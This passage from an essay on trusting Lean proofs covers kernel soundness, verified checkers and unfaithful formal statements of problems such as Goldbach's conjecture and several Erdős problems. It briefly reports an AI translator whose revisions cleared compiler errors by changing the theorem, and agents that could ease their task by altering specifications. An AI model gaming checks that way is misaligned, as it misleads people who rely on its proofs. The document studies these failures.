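Paulson also objects to storing proofs. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start either. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

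In his postmortem, published two days later, De Moura defends the separation between Lean's parts. Some users had proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel a malformed definition, which he calls misguided. An attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. Stored proofs make this possible because the kernel can examine a file without running any of the sender's programs.

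This is an advantage over the design that Paulson prefers. HOL Light has to run the sender's proof as a program, which is how Adams got it to accept a false lemma, so someone who fears a dishonest prover has good reason to want a file instead of a program.

Evidence soon emerged against Paulson's view of independent checkers. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam found in his first search, which the official kernel had missed. But these were test cases built to expose faults in the kernel, not proofs that anybody had believed. Paulson is still right if he means that no independent checker has yet saved mathematicians from a false theorem. The August fault got past nanoda, so even two checkers may not be enough.

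Paulson's case for small kernels is stronger than his case against stored proofs, and does not depend on it. Harrison notes in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that a kernel of this kind can easily be made to write out proofs for another program to check, as Adams later did for much of Flyspeck. Lean's developers have moved some way toward Paulson's position. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler forms, and it caught the false proofs based on the kernel's record of comparisons. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean.

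### Proving a kernel correct

Testing can find faults in a kernel but cannot show that none are left. A proof can show this for one kind of fault, the programmer's mistakes. To write such a proof, someone describes the logic mathematically, describes what the checking program does, and proves that the program accepts only statements that are true under the description of the logic.

Harrison attempted this for HOL Light, his own system, whose kernel he counts at about 400 lines. Almost all the bugs in this family of programs had involved renaming variables. For example, for every number x there is a number y different from x. If a program replaces x with y without first renaming the existing y, it concludes that some number is different from itself. Harrison described most of the basic kernel inside HOL Light and proved there that the kernel's rules, including renaming, are sound. His description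 left out the rules for adding definitions and simplified some features of the programming language.

He could not prove the kernel sound within its own logic. A sound kernel accepts only true statements, so it never accepts `False`. A proof of soundness therefore also proves that the logic is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof inside the logic itself. The proof has to assume something that the logic cannot prove, or concern a weaker logic.

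Harrison proved two consistency results, one for HOL Light without its axiom that an infinite collection exists, and one for HOL Light with it. Without the axiom, every type can be interpreted as a finite set, and all these sets fit inside a single infinite one. Ordinary HOL Light can prove that an infinite set exists, so it can prove this weaker version consistent. With the axiom, the types include the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on, each strictly larger than the last. Proving consistency then requires one collection big enough to contain all of them. HOL Light cannot prove that such a collection exists, so Harrison added its existence as an extra axiom. This axiom is easy to prove in standard set theory, so few mathematicians would doubt it.

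A bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would be unlikely to appear in this particular proof. He adds that Isabelle can recheck the steps that HOL Light records. The result is therefore good evidence against accidental faults, though not a guarantee.

Candle, the proof assistant that Kumar's company uses, takes the idea much further. It is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues (2025) prove that every fact the program exports is valid in HOL Light's logic, and their theorem covers the machine code that the processor executes. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the theorem applies to output on a special channel that the kernel controls. The channel is needed because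 a dishonest user could write a program that prints a line resembling a theorem. Candle thus closes the gap that Adams had used in HOL Light.

The developers verified Candle in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so by Gödel's theorem their soundness proof also needs an extra assumption about sets. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, Abrahamsson and Myreen add a function for fast calculation to the kernel and extend the soundness proof to cover it. Werner said people must trust this kind of mechanism blindly in proofs like that of the four color theorem, but in Candle they can rely on the soundness proof instead.

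Lean's logic is richer and harder to verify. Carneiro began with lean4lean, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. When Kumar published his disproof, the verification had not yet reached inductive types, where the shared bug was. De Moura says completing the verification would have exposed the bug.

Breitner did this first with con-leche, the checker that people later used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote the program and its proof under his close supervision, and Lean began to include it in October 2026. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a world of sets in which all of them hold. `False` holds in no such world, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it. De Moura reports that on the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel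 and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Since con-leche accepts Mathlib, the summer's kernel bugs had not let a contradiction into Mathlib, provided that the assumptions behind con-leche hold.

One of these assumptions is that the set theory in the proof is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results by Werner and Carneiro that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one adds the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets, and the standard axioms cannot prove that any exist. The paper adds that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The Collatz conjecture is one of these statements,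 so a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory has no further reason to doubt what Lean's logic proves about it.

Lean's official kernel, which had just turned out to have bugs, also checked the proof of con-leche. Harrison's reply applies here too, and other checkers can repeat the check. The Lean Kernel Arena uses con-leche's files as one of its tests, and kiota accepts them in under three minutes.

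A more practical risk is a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime, which con-leche depends on. The third August fault was in the runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so a fault in one compiler is very unlikely to affect both. Users can run all of Lean's kernels with a single command, which also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The remaining risks are hardware faults and faults that affect every one of these programs.

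AI has made this kind of verification practical for other checkers as well. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had agents build verified checkers for solvers. Solvers are programs that decide, for example, whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. Engineers can easily test a solution that a solver finds, but when the solver reports that no solution exists, they have to trust it or check a proof. The agents first wrote a specification and a soundness proof in Isabelle, then a fast program in Rust. The new checkers exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3, which de Moura created before Lean. Philipp freezes each specification after an independent review, so that the agents writing the program cannot make their task easier by changing what they have to prove.

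## Erdős problems and OpenAI's 2026 papers: when the code proves a different statement

A verified kernel protects against invalid proofs, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning equivalent to the informal statement it translates. In late 2025, AI systems began to settle open problems in Lean, and some of their proofs were valid but proved something other than what people had wanted to know.

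### Goldbach's conjecture with minus signs

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 3 + 17. Suppose someone moves everything to one side and writes the condition as n − p − q = 0:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0 := by
  intro n _ _
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hprime⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
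  exact ⟨p, p, hprime, hprime, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement, and the last three are a complete proof. There are no negative natural numbers, so Lean's subtraction on ℕ stops at zero. For n = 20, the primes p = q = 23 satisfy the equation, because 20 − 23 is 0 and 0 − 23 is also 0. For every n, the proof takes a prime at least as large as n, which exists because there are infinitely many primes, and uses it as both p and q. Every step is valid, so every kernel accepts the proof.

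With this kind of subtraction, n − p − q = 0 means n is at most p + q. The theorem is therefore that every even number is at most the sum of two primes, which doesn't address Goldbach's problem. Writing n = p + q or subtracting in the integers would have avoided the mistake.

The mistake is easy to overlook because the formula looks like ordinary algebra and Lean gives no warning. One clue is that the underscores in the proof's first line discard the assumptions that n is even and greater than 2, so the proof never uses them. Another is that 11, which is not the sum of two primes, also satisfies the formal condition, so testing 11 would have exposed the mistake. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, argues that such conjectures carry a relatively low risk of mistranslation because they involve only integers and elementary operations. That is plausible compared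 with advanced geometry, but the mistake here came from subtraction, one of the most elementary operations.

### False, vacuous and weakened statements

A formal statement that claims too much is usually false. The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zero was one example. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives another, in which an AI had to translate the textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In Mathlib, every square matrix has an "inverse", which is defined as the zero matrix when the matrix isn't invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

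When only a proof counts as success, a mistranslation that makes the formal statement false merely wastes effort. But with an open problem, a prover can usually succeed by proving either the statement or its negation, so it can disprove the false translation without showing anything about the real conjecture.

A statement is vacuous if nothing satisfies its conditions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. The collection once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient is odd for every power of x. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient of 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial fits this definition, so any claim about all such polynomials is true and easy to prove.

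The Goldbach theorem above is much weaker than intended, though it is neither false nor vacuous. Weakened statements are the hardest to notice, because their proofs are real and their conclusions look right. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's article on an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, calls this outcome "a theorem that is true and off target". Library conventions, like subtraction that stops at zero or an inverse for every matrix, can make a statement false, vacuous or weaker than intended.

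The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 unfaithful statements and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating the text | 140 | a missing assumption or a wrong "for all" |
| Overlooking how Lean represents something | 103 | coefficients above a polynomial's degree |
| Unwritten conventions in the source | 23 | a question meant only for large numbers |
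| Mistakes in passing on a problem | 15 | "equal to" where the original paper had "at most" |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | a misplaced parenthesis |
| Mathematical errors in the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

In 87 percent of the cases, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, but the translator mistranslated it. A misplaced parenthesis changed problem 1054, which asks whether certain ratios f(n)/n become arbitrarily large. The formal version instead asked whether infinitely many of the ratios are themselves infinite. The answer is obviously no, since each ratio is an ordinary fraction.

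### Erdős problems 124, 728 and 741

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, on the Lean statement of problem 124. Aristotle found a proof within hours.

The problem starts from a few whole numbers, called bases, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of the bases. In one version, the powers include 1, the zeroth power of each base, so the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, every number is a sum of terms from such a list if no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1.

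This condition is easy to confirm. Let x be any term in the list. For each base d, the earlier powers are 1, d, d² and so on, and they add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the earlier terms therefore add up to at least

$$\sum_{d} \frac{x-1}{d-1} \;\ge\; x-1,$$

so x exceeds their sum by at most 1. In the harder version, only powers from some exponent upward count. Each base's sum then falls short by a fixed amount, and the argument fails.

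Aristotle, Harmonic's AI, had proved the easier version of Erdős problem 124. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread from the Lean users' forum, Buzzard wrote that somebody who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone went crazy. Bloom replied the same day that Erdős had asked the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, and the harder one in the original 1996 paper. He thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Terence Tao also noted that Erdős had left out a key assumption.

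The Lean statement also had a flaw, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof was therefore valid, and it settled the question as Erdős had worded it in 1997. Only someone who knew the literature could tell that he had probably cared more about a harder question. In this case, judging the statement took more expertise than following the proof, while people usually hope formal proof will do the reverse.

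Problem 728 was so loosely worded that its literal version is trivial. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are not too small compared with n and a + b exceeds n by at least a multiple of log n. Taking n = 1 and b = a + 1 always works. For example, a = 3 and b = 4 give 3!·4! = 144, which divides 6! = 720. The corrected version adds an upper limit on how far a + b may exceed n, which rules out such solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument for a stricter reading, and Aristotle turned it into a formal proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls Problem 728 the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

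Some of Erdős's questions have several reasonable readings. AlphaProof Nexus, an agent from Google DeepMind, tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace the nine statements to seven problems and count only four as unambiguously resolved. One of the others, problem 741, concerns the density of a set, roughly the share of all natural numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density. The problem's English wording can fairly be translated into a formal statement about any of the three densities. The agent disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density, while the one with lower density remained open.

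Adamczewski and Bloom had an AI formalize 18 of the 68 open conjectures in their own benchmark, and Bloom reviewed every one. Where a problem allowed several readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

In a thread from the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Mathlib contributor Joseph Myers discussed an AI project on Erdős problems that had produced 137 fundamentally flawed solutions and 63 technically correct ones. He wrote that formalizing the solutions could help separate the two groups, but was not much help in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

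### A benchmark that was easier than it looked

Developers have long measured their provers on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, each stated in both ordinary language and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of each problem and found that more than half had discrepancies and that sixteen of the formal statements were impossible to prove.

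Far more often, the formal version was easier than the original. Ospanov and colleagues list 88 simplified problems and another 81 that they call excessively simplified. Some formal statements included the answer contestants had been asked to find. Others dropped part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only nonnegative numbers where the original covered all real numbers. Lean users had noticed this years earlier. In a thread from the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), one called it misleading to claim to have solved olympiad problems after proving much weaker versions.

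The simplifications inflated provers' scores. On the 36 excessively simplified problems in the benchmark's validation half, Goedel-V2, the best prover in the review, solved 86 percent of the original formal statements, but only 53 percent after Ospanov and colleagues restored the intended difficulty. Lean's kernel had correctly accepted the earlier proofs, which were valid for the simplified statements.

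### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in less than a day the company withdrew three of them for errors. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, the cause was a sign error. About 45 percent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but Buzzard reports that none of the three withdrawn papers did.

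Lean code accompanying a paper does not guarantee that the paper is correct. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that, for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published some Lean code with each paper but never claimed that the code stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that several formalizations were unfinished when the company decided to release them.

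Buzzard's example is paper 194, which presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this already impressive, but it is not the conjecture. Comparator would not reveal the difference, because OpenAI's challenge file for this paper also contains the corollary instead of the conjecture.

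In these 38 cases, unlike the Goldbach example, the formal statements may all be faithful translations of something in the papers. But a reader would be mistaken to assume that a Lean file certifies the paper it accompanies. Even when the statements match, the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that one of Aristotle's formalizations repaired a gap in ChatGPT's draft, and that this was noticed only afterwards.

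Buzzard lists questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially one written by an AI, before trusting it as proof of a theorem. He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and only then whether the code compiles. Successful compilation means little to someone who doesn't know which theorem the code proves. A full check must also rule out extra axioms and altered definitions, which comparator does automatically. Five weeks after the release, nobody had answered all of these questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

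### People reading formal statements

A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean can often quickly judge whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check with confidence that AI had formalized his own research papers correctly. By his own account he was probably the worst student in the class, but he had the great advantage of knowing exactly what his theorems meant.

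People are less reliable when they check other people's problems. A reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but a later audit of 100 statements from an early version, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had changed in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Zhang and colleagues had three people independently judge 59 AI translations of textbook statements, and any two of them agreed on only 76 to 91 percent. In one case, they disagreed about whether a theorem states a property that the type of its objects already guarantees.

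Formal proof therefore remains a good example of easy judging in terms of effort and capability, even when people have to read the statement. It is much less reliable once the statement counts as part of the work, since a reviewer who misses one unfaithful statement in ten is far less reliable than any current kernel.

The maintainers of Formal Conjectures also test their statements. They ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, much like trying n = 11 in the Goldbach example, and the collection now contains 2,144 such tests. They also regularly run AlphaProof, a DeepMind prover, on the collection. When it proves or disproves something, they inspect the result and usually find a mistake in the statement. For now, an unexpectedly easy proof is a useful sign of a misstated problem, but it will become less informative as provers get better at solving the real problems.

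### Translating back

Someone who cannot read Lean can have an AI translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes such an audit. The translator sees only the Lean code, so it cannot copy the original wording and hide any discrepancy. A second AI then judges whether the two informal statements imply each other.

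Ospanov and colleagues tested an automatic judge that works by back-translation. Two AI systems, Herald and Kimina, each got up to 128 attempts to formalize every problem in half of miniF2F. The automatic judge rated Herald successful on 97.5 percent of the problems, while human experts rated it successful on 62.7 percent. For Kimina, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts examined only the first translation that compiled. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was too strict, passing 58.6 percent of Kimina's translations while the experts passed 88.1 percent. A plausible explanation is that a judge that makes occasional mistakes will eventually approve a wrong translation if it sees enough candidates. A prover that keeps searching for a bug in a kernel poses the same problem, but an AI judge errs much more often than a kernel.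 Back-translation makes judging easier and lets people who know no Lean do it, but it is a poor filter for a system that keeps trying until something passes.

### Proving that two versions agree

If a person has already approved one formal version of a statement, a machine can try to prove that a new version is equivalent to it, and the kernel checks the implication in each direction. But any two theorems imply each other, since a proof of the second can ignore the first. In this sense, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. BEq, the method Zhang and colleagues used, therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from and allows only a limited search.

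They took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed and compared them with other translations of the same statements, all of which two AI judges had accepted. BEq proved equivalence for 113 of the 183 pairs, or 62 percent, and left the rest undecided. It succeeded for just under half of the pairs whose two versions were written differently. *DRIFT* (2025) likewise found that a related check, BEq+, can miss equivalent statements because of differences in style.

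A proof that a translation is equivalent to an approved version is strong evidence that the translation is correct, and running the check requires no mathematical ability. Failing to prove equivalence tells us very little, as with failed proof checks in general. The method also requires an approved version, which a new problem lacks. A person must still judge one version carefully before many translations can be checked against it.

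### When the translator is better than the judge

The easiest method is to ask an AI whether a formal statement is faithful, but results vary a good deal with the material. *MathAtlas* (2026) reports that CriticLean, a model for judging Lean translations, did well on two existing test sets and notably worse on a new one. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that a single verdict on a whole statement does not show which part is wrong.

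Zhang and colleagues got better results by accepting a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the human majority on 54 of the 59 translations that people had also judged. The majority agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections. By this measure, the AI judges were about as good as a human reviewer, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

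Compilation alone is a much weaker test, and relying on it can do harm. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 translated 227 textbook statements without any tools. Only 54 translations compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of those. When the model was given the compiler's error messages and allowed to revise its work, 203 compiled, but the judges accepted only 127. The number of translations that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. Some revisions had evidently removed the error message by changing the theorem.

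The judges' usefulness also depends on how good the translator is. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that a judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

A judge for whom m and f are both 10 percent makes mistakes on 10 percent of the translations, however many of them are wrong. If a weak translator gets 30 percent wrong, 79 percent of the judge's rejections are justified. If a strong translator gets only 1 percent wrong, 8 percent of the rejections are justified. Judging the weak translator is easy in the reliability sense, because the verdicts are wrong less often than the translations. With the strong translator, the verdicts are wrong ten times as often as the translations.

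Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations into Lean by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled. Opus 5.5 itself and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections more closely. They found real translation errors in only four (about 1 percent of all translations that compiled) and attributed 32 rejections (about 7 percent) to the judge's errors alone. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently although Lean could prove them equivalent.

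The reviewers were also AI systems, and tests against human verdicts suggest that they miss about one error in six. More seriously, nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted. Anyone relying on a formal proof needs to know how many unfaithful statements a judge accepts, but no one has measured this for the newest translators.

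## The classification of finite simple groups: statements that take thousands of lines

Goldbach's conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem take a line or two to state in Lean, and people can still get such statements wrong. The classification of finite simple groups takes thousands of lines to state because it is a list, and Lean needs a definition for every entry.

A group is a collection of transformations that includes the inverse of each one and the result of performing any two in succession. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers factor into primes. The cube's rotation group breaks down into three simple groups with two elements each and one with three (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24). The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a simple group, which doesn't break down any further.

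According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. One family is the cyclic groups of prime order, and another is the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. The other 16 are of Lie type and come from matrices over finite number systems. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

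### Why the statement is so long

Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the classification in Lean without proving it. In this version, any finite simple group is cyclic with a prime number of elements, or alternating, or satisfies one of two conditions named `is_of_lie_type` and `is_sporadic_group`. This takes only a few lines of Lean, but a reader has to know what the two names stand for. `is_of_lie_type` covers sixteen families. Groupprops' *Classification of finite simple groups* warns that many families include a few small groups that are not simple, and that some groups occur in more than one family. `is_sporadic_group` covers 26 groups, each with its own construction.

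For most of the six pariahs, the sporadic groups that do not occur inside the Monster, van Doorn used a presentation. This is a short list of elements that generate the group, with equations they satisfy. The dodecahedron's group has a presentation with two elements, a and b:

$$a^2 = b^3 = (ab)^5 = 1.$$

If someone typed 4 instead of 5, the equations would describe the cube's rotation group, which has 24 elements, and if they typed 6, the equations would describe an infinite group. Lean accepts all three definitions, and few readers could tell from the equations which one is right. No program can even decide, for every presentation, whether the group has more than one element.

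A theorem can be very hard to prove and still have a short statement. The Odd Order Theorem, a major step in the classification, establishes that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it breaks down into cyclic groups. Its statement takes two lines in Mathlib's vocabulary. According to the Reservoir page for a July 2026 Lean proof, a community benchmark already contained an independent statement of the theorem, so the prover had no influence over the definitions.

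### 43 million lines of proof, 5,600 lines of definitions

In a 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, a Lean user proposed the classification as a challenge for AI because the proof was hopelessly long for people to formalize. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in October 2026. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original one. The agents had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, most substantially in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof uses a different argument.

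The statement they proved is in Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write all the mathematics and review each other's work, following plans and review criteria written by people. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions on which the theorem's meaning depends. As of mid-November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Tau Ceti's documentation describes definitions formalized by AI as "a priori, untrustworthy", and its developers hope to build trust in them by proving many more theorems about them.

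Buzzard's other example is the Hodge conjecture, which concerns which topological features of shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns such a feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib doesn't define this map. A proposed formal statement for DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection therefore relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

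### Testing a definition without reading all of it

One can check a definition by proving that the object it describes has the properties it should have, instead of reading it line by line. For the presentation above, it is enough to prove that the group is simple and has 60 elements, because only one such group exists. The versions with 4 and 6 both fail this test. The survey *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* describes similar tests as ordinary practice for Mathlib, whose contributors try out a candidate definition by formalizing standard theorems about it.

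The most informative tests use properties that only the intended object has. Gonthier used such a property for the real numbers in his proof of the four color theorem. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, notes that, given the classification, the number of elements identifies a finite simple group except in two situations. Two different groups have 20,160 elements, and two of the Lie-type families contain infinitely many pairs of groups of equal size. None of these groups is sporadic, so proving that a formal "Monster" is simple and has the right number of elements shows that it is the Monster, however complicated its construction.

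Höhn proved both facts for 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, none of them pariahs. He used his own definitions, so someone would still have to prove that they describe the same groups as Axiom's. The test also assumes that the published classification is correct. That is reasonable for someone who believes the theorem and wants to check the formal statement, but not for someone who wants the formal proof to establish the theorem.

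Tests like these used to take a lot of work. The student thesis *Formalisation of the finite simple Conway groups in Lean* covers just three of the sporadic groups and formalizes only part of the proof that one of them is simple.

Another test is to prove that two independent definitions agree. Axiom's library defines the Monster as the symmetry group of a 196,884-dimensional algebra. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*, Popov and Rastelli (2026) constructed a different object, the infinite-dimensional moonshine module, and proved that its symmetries form the same group. A mistake in either construction would almost certainly have prevented the proof. They had first copied Axiom's definitions word for word, but Lean treated the copies as different objects, so Axiom's theorems did not apply to them. When they used Axiom's own definitions instead, the kernel could confirm the connection.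 In Flyspeck, by contrast, people had to compare the hand-copied definitions manually.

Guu (2026) connected the same two libraries in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* and is more cautious. He points out that proving two formal objects equivalent does not show that either is the one mathematicians mean. This is true in principle, but both definitions of the Monster could be wrong only if two very different constructions led to the same wrong group.

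Looking for examples also helps. After an outside reviewer's report, Popov and Rastelli searched their library for theorems with assumptions that nothing can satisfy, and marked 97 declarations as vacuous, none of them a main result. For six of the main theorems, they also gave a concrete example that meets every assumption.

Definitions are easiest to judge when other people have already reviewed and used them. A benchmark on Lean's website asks for problems that contributors can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. That rule would exclude the classification, because most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib.

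### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to check a theorem about liquid vector spaces that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The team that finished the large formal proof in 2022 had to convince outsiders that its definitions were right. Johan Commelin, who led the work, worried that people would be indifferent because Scholze had already proved the theorem. But Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze himself was not entirely sure of it.

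Buzzard recalls in a Zulip Chat Archive thread that the core of the argument, an eight-page proof about objects from undergraduate mathematics, took the team six months. Deducing Scholze's theorem from it took less than ten lines on paper but over a year in Lean. The theorem is about Ext groups, which Lean's library did not have, so the team had to define them and develop their theory before it could state the result.

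The finished statement was short, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the definitions behind it were correct. The team therefore added a folder of examples, which it describes on the Lean community blog. Each file confirms that one of the main objects in the statement behaves as expected. The team tried to make the files readable for mathematicians with almost no Lean experience. A visitor can look through the examples, read the final statement, and be reasonably confident that the team met the challenge.

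Scholze's theorem is that certain Ext groups are zero. If a faulty definition had made every Ext group zero, the theorem would have been trivially true. One standard fact rules this out: Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ) has two elements, where ℤ is the group of whole numbers under addition and ℤ/2 is the group with two elements. A mathematician who knows this fact can use it to test the definition without understanding how Lean constructs Ext.

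The reader still has to decide whether the examples are enough to identify the object. The team chose the examples, so a dishonest team could have picked facts that its faulty definition satisfies. A suspicious reader would do better to choose the tests, which is more practical now that an AI can often write the proofs.

AI-written libraries need far more documentation of this kind. Popov and Rastelli's library has 3.8 million lines, and their companion book has 2,807 pages. For each theorem, the book prints the Lean statement, explains its conventions, and discusses how the statement could have been wrong or vacuous. Even the short version has 258 pages.

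### When a proof is evidence for its own statement

Buzzard writes on Xena that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof rules out many possible mistakes in the statement. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, for example, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the formal list. The statement would then be false, and a correct kernel would never accept a proof of it. The same argument applies to the other 25 sporadic groups, since mathematicians already know that they exist and belong to none of the families.

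A definition can also cover too much. If `is_of_lie_type` accidentally covered every group of matrices over a finite number system, the theorem would be almost trivial and uninformative, because every finite group can be written as a group of such matrices.

A theorem is easier to prove when a definition in its assumptions covers too little. Guu gives the example of a library in which `IsPrime` means "prime and greater than 3". The library can correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who assumes `IsPrime` just means "prime" will overlook that 2 and 3 are exceptions.

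| Where the definition appears | It covers too little | It covers too much |
|---|---|---|
| In the assumptions | The theorem gets easier: "primes" without 2 and 3 | The theorem claims more and may be false |
| In the conclusion | The theorem claims more and may be false: a list without the Monster | The theorem gets easier: all matrix groups count as Lie type |

The classification assumes only that G is a finite simple group, and Mathlib has well-tested definitions of all three terms. The list of groups is in the conclusion, so Axiom's success is good evidence that the list omits nothing but weak evidence that it contains nothing extra. The proof's length doesn't rule out extra groups either, because the agents worked from the published argument and could have missed a shortcut, and one extra group would hardly have shortened the proof anyway. A reviewer with limited time should therefore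 look for definitions that are too loose. Proving that every group on the list is simple would catch some of them.

The classification can sometimes remain true even if a definition covers too little. If someone started the alternating groups at six objects instead of five, the dodecahedron's rotation group would drop out of that family. The classification would still hold because this group also belongs to a family of Lie type, but the mistake could mislead someone who reused the definition of "alternating group" elsewhere.

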